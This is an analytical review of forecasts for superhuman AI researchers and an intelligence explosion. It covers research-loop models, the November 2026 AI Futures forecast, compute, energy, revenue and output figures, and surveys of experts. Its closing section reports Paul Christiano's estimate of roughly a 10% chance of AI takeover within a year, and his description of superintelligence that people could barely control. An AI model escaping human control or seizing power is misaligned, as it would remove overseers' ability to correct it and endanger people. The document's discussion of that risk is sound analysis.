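Tadepalli's alternative model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share almost instantly, but the tasks left to people still slow the research down. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

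How much the remaining human work slows research depends on how well finished tasks can make up for unfinished ones. When AI does 90% of the work, the tenfold limit on speed holds only if every task is indispensable. Tadepalli assumes moderate substitution between tasks, which raises the limit to about 370 times. The higher limit applies if, for example, a hundred cheap experiments can partly replace one person's good judgement about which experiment to run.

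Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's task set. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At the pace METR measured for models since 2023, three doublings take about 13 months and would leave people with less than 7% of their original share.

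That seems too fast, because METR's task set has few long tasks and real research probably contains more. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, three doublings would leave about a third of the human work. But this doesn't change the conclusion much, because efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulations.

In 49% of the simulations, both conditions hold and an explosion follows. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it only reflects how widely the published estimates vary. An explosion happens in none of the simulations where efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out compute for experiments and training. If that compute limits progress, explosions would be less common than in the simulations.

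Progress could also come in a spurt that soon runs out, which for a while would look just like the start of an explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Similarly, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI is better at some parts of research than others.

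### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration as a number that companies could measure. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in research productivity from a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. They take the first quantity as 1 and the third as 6.5, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

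Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' speed was still in doubt. If uplift rose from nothing to the fourfold figure that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, each point corresponds to an increase of about 9%. The true increase is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They concluded in September that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

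The October poll, in which staff reported an average uplift of 12x, doesn't much change that. Reported uplift tripled in six months while Anthropic's own index was gaining about 29 points a year, which comes to roughly 8% per point. But the 15% threshold is uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89 for language models, it falls to about 8%, which is where Anthropic's staff surveys would put the company.

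Progress can speed up even when the loop falls short of the threshold, because the threshold applies to a company that adds no people or chips, and real companies keep adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the strength of the loop from the speed of progress. More productive researchers can make progress faster without making it self-amplifying. The loop can also pass the threshold before anyone notices a change. In the example with λ at 0.6, the second doubling takes only 7% less time than the first, a difference far too small for any current index to detect.

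Companies also learn from each other, so an industry can pass the threshold even if no single company has. Suppose the threshold is 1, and improvements at each of two companies feed back into its own research with a strength of 0.7 and into its rival's with a strength of 0.4. Neither company would accelerate alone, but together they reach 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Even accurate measurements at one company would not show that the two together had passed the threshold.

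### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project combines many of these considerations in a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. The model estimates how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) an Automated Coder would need, then simulates how automation changes the pace of research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes an earlier version, argues that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, but adds that the group's own forecasts rely on both.

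In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by requiring a new training run before a software improvement takes effect. This delay, which the growth equation leaves out, makes very fast explosions less likely.

The forecast of 10 November starts from METR's figure of a 1.9-fold pace at Anthropic and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. (The factor of 1.6 in the previous section compares Anthropic with what it could do today without AI, rather than with its own past.) If AI caused only half of the extra speed, the figure would be 1.45. If AI caused 80% but the overall pace were 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, it would be about 1.24.

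Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration. | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially. | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has recently. | Late 2027 |
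| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last, and this gain keeps rising. | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Software improvement can sustain itself on fixed hardware. | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The simulation is right, and AI has already raised the pace 1.7-fold. | February 2027 (median) |

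A simpler calculation shows why the METR report moved these dates so much. The group's rule of thumb in August was that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20x. On those figures, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But a 1.7-fold pace needs an uplift of about 4.7x, if labour and experiments matter equally and software supplies 60% of progress. Starting from 4.7x in November leaves only 2.4 doublings, so the same growth rate gives November 2027, half a year earlier.

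The second and fourth rows of the table differ in how much each index point multiplies uplift, the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues call the hardest to measure. If that factor stays constant, uplift grows exponentially and a SAR arrives in 2028, but if it keeps rising, a SAR arrives in 2027. Lifland and colleagues infer that it has risen recently. The staff surveys, at 8% or 9% per point throughout, don't clearly show a rise, but they are poor evidence either way.

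Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away if software can keep improving itself on fixed hardware. Whether software can do this is disputed, and the model assumes that it can. The model therefore estimates how fast an intelligence explosion would be, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

### How much weight the February date can bear

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulated futures with different values for the uncertain quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and in half of those a SAR arrived by that date. When they also required a speed-up from AI of only 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because the simulations that passed both tests were growing more slowly than those that passed only the first.

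Filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the simulation is basically right. But in August, even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Seeing one that large is a reason to trust the simulation less. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the simulation in August, and thought that if it was wrong, an acceleration this large had a 30% chance. After seeing one, their confidence should fall to about 55%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's structure and its numbers, but reached no firm conclusion.

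The surprise might also mean that METR's estimate is too high. When a rough measurement differs from a forecast that had some basis, the best guess usually lies between the two. The low end of METR's range, 1.3x, is much easier to reconcile with what the group expected in August.

A more specific reason to doubt the February date is that, in the typical simulation that survived the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The experiments on open-ended research are evidence against this, since agents that could do all the engineering still wrote papers that experts clearly rejected. Some evidence does support the simulation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. But making good decisions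 at single points in a project is easier than steering a project for months.

The model also relies on a guess about how much research taste far beyond the human range would help. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median has ideas 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, extending the same curve to nine standard deviations gives a factor of 3.7³, or about 50. No such researcher has been observed, so no data can confirm the figure.

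The agreement among the other methods is less reassuring than it looks because most of their inputs, including METR's report, the staff surveys and the automation figures, describe one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic sped up partly because it was late to benefit from reasoning training, or because it gave its staff more compute for experiments, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues, who published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, say their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. That confidence is fair for the claim that a SAR could arrive in 2027, since several methods give that year without the filtered model. It is harder to defend for their claim that a SAR probably will arrive then, which depends on METR's guess about AI's share being roughly right and on recent trends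 continuing for another year.

The group's 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on further assumptions. Someone who gives a SAR a 75% chance of arriving by then and TED-AI a 50% chance must believe that if a SAR does arrive before 2028, there is a two-in-three chance that TED-AI follows, also before 2028. For that to happen, the loop would have to become very fast and its gains spread well beyond AI research.

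Cunningham and colleagues doubt the second part. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that most other work requires, and expect a self-sustaining acceleration in the narrow ones first. Software design and mathematics might then advance quickly while fields that depend on data from the outside world improved slowly. But they also describe how the gap could close. A system searching only for better benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new skill from very few examples, which would make a shortage of data in other fields matter much less.

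## Figures on chips, electricity, investment and output

So far, AI has progressed while companies bought far more chips every year, though software that improved itself would need no new ones. If growth in chip purchases has to slow around 2030, superhuman AI may be more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of similar length. Economic figures can also help check what AI companies say about their models, since AI that did the work of many people should measurably affect sales, output or wages.

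### Growth in computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but Epoch AI could not rule out chance. By July, Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next chip generation, Rubin.

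Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A model writes its output one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again. A chip with faster memory can therefore run more agents even if it does arithmetic no faster. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Agent capacity is still more relevant to the research loop than raw computing power, because it determines how many automated researchers the world could run with the same software.

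| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6x | 5.5 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Compute for training leading language models | 5x | 5 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | 7.6 months |

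Anthropic and OpenAI can expand their AI compute faster than the world total grows because the leading companies still use a minority of that total, as Epoch AI points out. They can't keep this up for long. A company that started with 15% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled its own every year, while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, would have all of it in less than four and a half years.

The largest AI data centre by electrical power in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. These are estimates, often based on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch expects one in five to be wrong by a factor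 of more than 1.4.

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it is about to stall. In June Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips in July, and that no site would be much larger until 15 months later, in the second half of 2027. At the old rate, the record would have grown more than fourfold in that time.

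A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that required a far bigger training run at one site would therefore probably not arrive before late 2027. Companies can loosen this constraint by linking several sites, which they rarely do today, or by devoting more of a site to one run.

### Electricity and money

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects much slower growth in electricity use. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that data centres' use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

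The IEA's figure for electricity use doubles in five years, while computing power doubles in nine months, partly because the IEA counts all data centres, including those that only store files and run websites. Chips also do more work per unit of electricity each year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, which implies an efficiency gain of about a third.

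These two factors don't close the gap. If AI facilities used 120 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a guess), three quarters of the increase the IEA projects would bring them to about 506 in 2030, growth of about a third a year. With efficiency also rising by a third each year, their computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year. A starting figure of 100 or 150 gives nearly the same result. The IEA's outlook implies that hardware growth will slow well before 2030. The agency attributes the limits on growth to waits for grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all.

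Money could run short sooner than electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building at the same pace.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, cited investors' worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

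Lower share prices make new projects harder to finance, but they don't remove chips that are already running. Builders have already started building the largest sites due to open in 2027. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Companies can renegotiate or break such commitments, so a long slump would matter a great deal for 2029, but it would probably come too late to make much difference to a SAR in 2027.

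### Soon or much later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superhuman AI will come "this decade or bust". He reasons that companies have increased their inputs at a rate that can't continue, so a large share of the progress that more hardware will ever bring falls within a few years.

Anthropic's spending shows how near the limit is. The company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If that rate, about $40 billion a year, quadrupled every year, it would reach about $10 trillion by late 2030, roughly a third of current US annual output. After that, compute would grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the usual fall in the price of compute at about 30% a year, so a fixed budget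 buys 1.43 times as much each year.

Nobody knows how much compute superhuman AI requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks it will take at most six more tenfold increases and spreads the probability evenly across them. If compute quadruples every year from 2027 to 2030, it covers 2.4 of the six increases, which gives a 40% chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2030, or 10 percentage points a year. Once growth slows to 1.43-fold a year, each year adds only 2.6 points, and the total reaches 75% in about 2044.

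Software progress makes the drop after 2030 much smaller. If software efficiency also improves 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimated, compute and software together give a tenfold gain each year until 2030 and a 3.6-fold gain each year after that. A forecaster who allows for ten tenfold increases in this combined measure also gets a 10% chance each year until 2030. The yearly chance then falls only to 5.5%, and the cumulative chance reaches 75% in 2037.

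The second forecaster assumes that software keeps improving at the same pace when hardware growth slows. If researchers need ever more compute for their experiments, software progress will slow too, and the drop after 2030 will be nearly as steep as in the first example. If AI takes over the research, software could speed up enough to replace the lost hardware growth, and superhuman AI would be no less likely to arrive in a given year after 2030 than in one before. The "bust" half of Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore weaker. The hardware slowdown is close to certain, but how much it delays AI depends on the same disputed quantities as the models of self-improvement.

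The argument also gives little support to 2027 in particular, because it raises the odds for the whole period up to about 2030. In spring 2026, Todd thought that existing trends would lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the compute needed to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and put the median arrival date at about 2050. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up research as it improves. In a typical run, AI went from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s.

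### Forecasting from revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies can train a model to do well on a test, but customers will pay for it only if they find it useful. By his figures, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

This apparent acceleration could arise without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company has $9 billion of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

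Todd thought the next few months would show whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast after it caught up. Fortune's report on the company's filing gives a partial answer. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, which is closer to OpenAI's old pace than to Anthropic's. OpenAI's own annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November. A shortage of chips to serve customers may explain some of the slowdown. Still, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the same months that METR judged its models to be improving twice as fast as before.

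In August, Lifland and colleagues used revenue, along with time horizons and coding uplift, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. A revenue forecast requires a growth rate and a guess at how much AI companies would be earning at that point.

For example, Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. If an Automated Coder corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year, they would reach that level in early 2028 with 4.7-fold growth a year, or in the second half of 2028 with threefold growth. If it corresponds to $3 trillion, the dates become late 2028 and the second half of 2029. Being wrong about the threshold by a factor of three therefore moves the date by only 9 to 12 months.

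The bigger weakness is that revenue depends on more than a model's ability. It rises when a company hires more salespeople or wins customers from a rival that isn't in the total, and it can stagnate when competition drives prices down. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A company might also use an Automated Coder for its own research without selling it.

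Lifland and colleagues found it "somewhat encouraging" that their three methods gave similar dates. The agreement supports those dates only modestly, because the forecasters had to choose the revenue threshold themselves, and someone who already expects an Automated Coder in 2029 is likely to think a threshold is reasonable if it gives that date.

Todd also watches the rental price of chips, which would be difficult to keep secret. An H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could fully replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, a company could profitably pay up to $500 an hour for the chip, or 250 times the current price. Prices rose by 30% in about four months in early 2026, after years of decline. That rise is tiny by comparison, and the popularity of coding tools could easily explain it. A rise of several hundred per cent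 would be much harder to explain without AI that replaces a lot of skilled labour.

### Effects on output

Most of the measurable effect of AI on the US economy has come from building data centres rather than from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small for such a large building programme because most of the money is spent on imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

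Official figures support him. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because of investment in AI.

GDP might not reveal superhuman AI even if it existed. Economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* predicted growth of 3.5% a year if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The American economy grew faster than that in the third quarter without any such AI, so one quarter or even one year of strong growth would be very weak evidence that it had arrived.

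The economists may be far too cautious. The models that Karger and colleagues review range from Daron Acemoglu's, in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, to one of an economy after AGI, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Most of the disagreement among the experts surveyed was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would exist.

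The effects of AI should show up in programming earlier than in most work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence than a survey, but developers told to double their output can split the same work into more pull requests, and a firm usually reverses only changes that cause obvious problems.

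Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding as before, since developers do 2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases.

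A sceptic can say that writing code was never the main constraint. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the changes and persuade people to use the result, and AI has so far helped less with those steps. Another reading is that teams designed their routines around the speed at which people write code, and that releases will catch up as teams hand reviewing and testing to AI too. Releases may also have become larger, and many programs that AI makes worthwhile, such as a tool for one office, never appear in public figures.

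Both readings fit the data. If the sceptic is right, coding activity will keep rising while releases stay nearly flat. If routines are the obstacle, releases should begin to grow faster than coding within a year or two. The weak growth in downloads is poor evidence either way about AI research, because people have limited time for new apps, whereas an AI company can use as much good research as it can get.

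The same numbers provide a rough check on Anthropic's claims. Each doubling of coding activity went with about 19% more releases. If research output responded the same way, the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic would mean 1.7 times as much output per person. That is close to the lowest of the estimates based on Kwa's method and far below what Anthropic's staff reported in surveys.

### Whether slow adoption delays superhuman AI

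Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey reasoned similarly. They expected considerable progress in AI by 2030 but economic growth close to past trends, citing slow adoption among other reasons.

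People with short timelines can accept all of this. AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI, and they are adopting it quickly themselves. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. Mathematicians have also adopted AI quickly. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using it rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

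A large productivity gain confined to AI research would barely show up in national statistics. If the leading companies employed 20,000 researchers and engineers, and AI made each of them as productive as four, the gain would equal 60,000 extra workers, or less than 0.04% of the American workforce. Statisticians also generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs, so quadrupling research productivity on the same budget adds nothing to GDP until the company sells the results. Weak productivity figures are therefore almost no evidence against a SAR in 2027, though they are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy.

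Slow adoption could still delay that research indirectly, by reducing the money available for chips. AI companies buy chips with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect much more revenue later. If customers take ten years to reorganise their work around AI, sales will fall short, investors will withdraw, and the growth in compute will slow several years before physical limits would require it. Companies that automate their research in 2027 would mostly use chips they already have or have ordered. If it takes them until the 2030s, they will first need the rest of the economy to start paying for AI.

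## Surveys, forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

Using task lengths, uplift and revenue to predict when superhuman AI will arrive requires deciding how far to trust each of them. Surveys collect such judgements from many people. Some surveys are now old enough to compare with what happened. Surveys also show how much the answers depend on the wording of the questions.

### What AI researchers expected

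*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the largest survey of AI researchers so far. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023, before companies introduced reasoning models. In the combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

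Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, so the 10% figure may not match any individual's forecast. For example, if one researcher in ten were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the other nine ruled out anything before 2040, the average would be 10% by 2027. About half of the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their 2027 figures depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curves.

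The other half started from probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and named a year for each. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while people who started from dates put the 50% point at 2057. The format alone moved the answer by 17 years, more than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is still real, because both surveys mixed the two formats.

The 69-year gap between automating every task (2047) and automating every occupation (2116) is a larger effect of the same kind. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but the two questions differed in at least two ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date. Also, only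 the question about tasks (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. This answer bears more directly on the forecasts for 2027. It is hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, since a machine that beats people at every task also beats them at AI research. The question about AI researchers was one of the questions about occupations, which may explain the caution.

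The researchers did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly either. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Yet the median respondent gave even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The version they read argued that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast in under five years.

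AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, questioned more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The median respondent expected AI to first solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

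### Panels and prediction platforms

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events). It also surveys the general public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

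The institute defined AGI strictly. A system on sale must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

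The "if" matters because the headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40% (80% × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which would be in the late 2050s based on the experts' other answers (25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065). This calculation is rough, since it combines medians that may come from different people, but it shows that the typical expert's estimate was later than "AGI by 2050" suggests.

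The panel's answers about METR's time horizons are not very consistent. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so these answers imply that each doubling would soon take around three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but more likely many of them answered each question separately. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the eight-hour horizon, which implies a much milder slowdown.

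On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. METR has measured doubling times of between 3.6 and 7 months, and at those rates an eight-hour horizon would follow within five to ten months. METR's method is weakest at the 80% level, but the error would have to be very large for the 2030 date to be right.

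The panel's views have changed slowly. Members twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Over nine months, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the second round, the experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact would reach level 10. If superintelligence would have an impact that large, 11% is roughly the chance they give of seeing its full effects by 2040. The figure is weaker evidence of when such a system could first exist.

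Critics objected to an earlier question from the institute, in the survey's first wave in 2025. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match. Critics said there was no option below the slow scenario, even though that scenario included AI that could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher. They also said this framing could make fast progress seem normal before anyone had answered. One of the survey's authors replied that "best match" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse.

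The other complaint was that the institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when members had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid". A member who was 99% sure that the share would be 30% and one who was only 51% sure would both answer 30. Someone who expected either an unmistakable explosion or no progress at all would have no good answer. The institute accepted the point and rewrote the result as a forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid".

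The complaint about the report was right, but the one about the slow scenario has held up less well, at least for software. AI passed a 50% success rate on METR's eight-hour tasks in early 2026, nearly five years before the scenario's date, though real freelance jobs are messier.

Wording can matter far more when the probabilities are small. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

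Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, gives much earlier dates than the panel. According to 80,000 Hours, its forecasters in February 2026 averaged a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. By 2025 it had fallen to 2031, and both the 25% and 50% dates then got later by about two years. Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict in requiring general robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, and too loose in not requiring long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore automate AI research without meeting the definition, or meet the definition while being unable to do most remote jobs.

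| Group and date | Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a tournament, 2022 | Metaculus's AGI | Late 2040s | – |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, 2023 | Metaculus's AGI | About 2029 | 2043 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | Early 2030s | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | Metaculus's AGI | 2029 | 2033 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | The panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so by 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |

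Knowledge of AI explains at most part of the spread in forecasts. Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters answered the same question only about a year apart, and their answers differed by almost two decades. Samotsvety's members had studied AI more closely, but people who already think AI is important are also more likely to study it. 80,000 Hours suspects a similar bias among Metaculus users. The superforecasters have shown skill at questions about the next year or two, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to unprecedented events.

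### Named forecasters after METR's report

All the figures in the table predate METR's November report, and several well-known people have changed their forecasts since. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra calling the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She added that, "naively", it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

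Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking for himself in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if development continues at its current pace. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He thought the risk of an AI takeover within that year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down.

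Christiano's reasons included METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing. The new evidence seems to have changed his dates more than his theory. His one-in-three chance is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI before 2028, although he was describing something more powerful.

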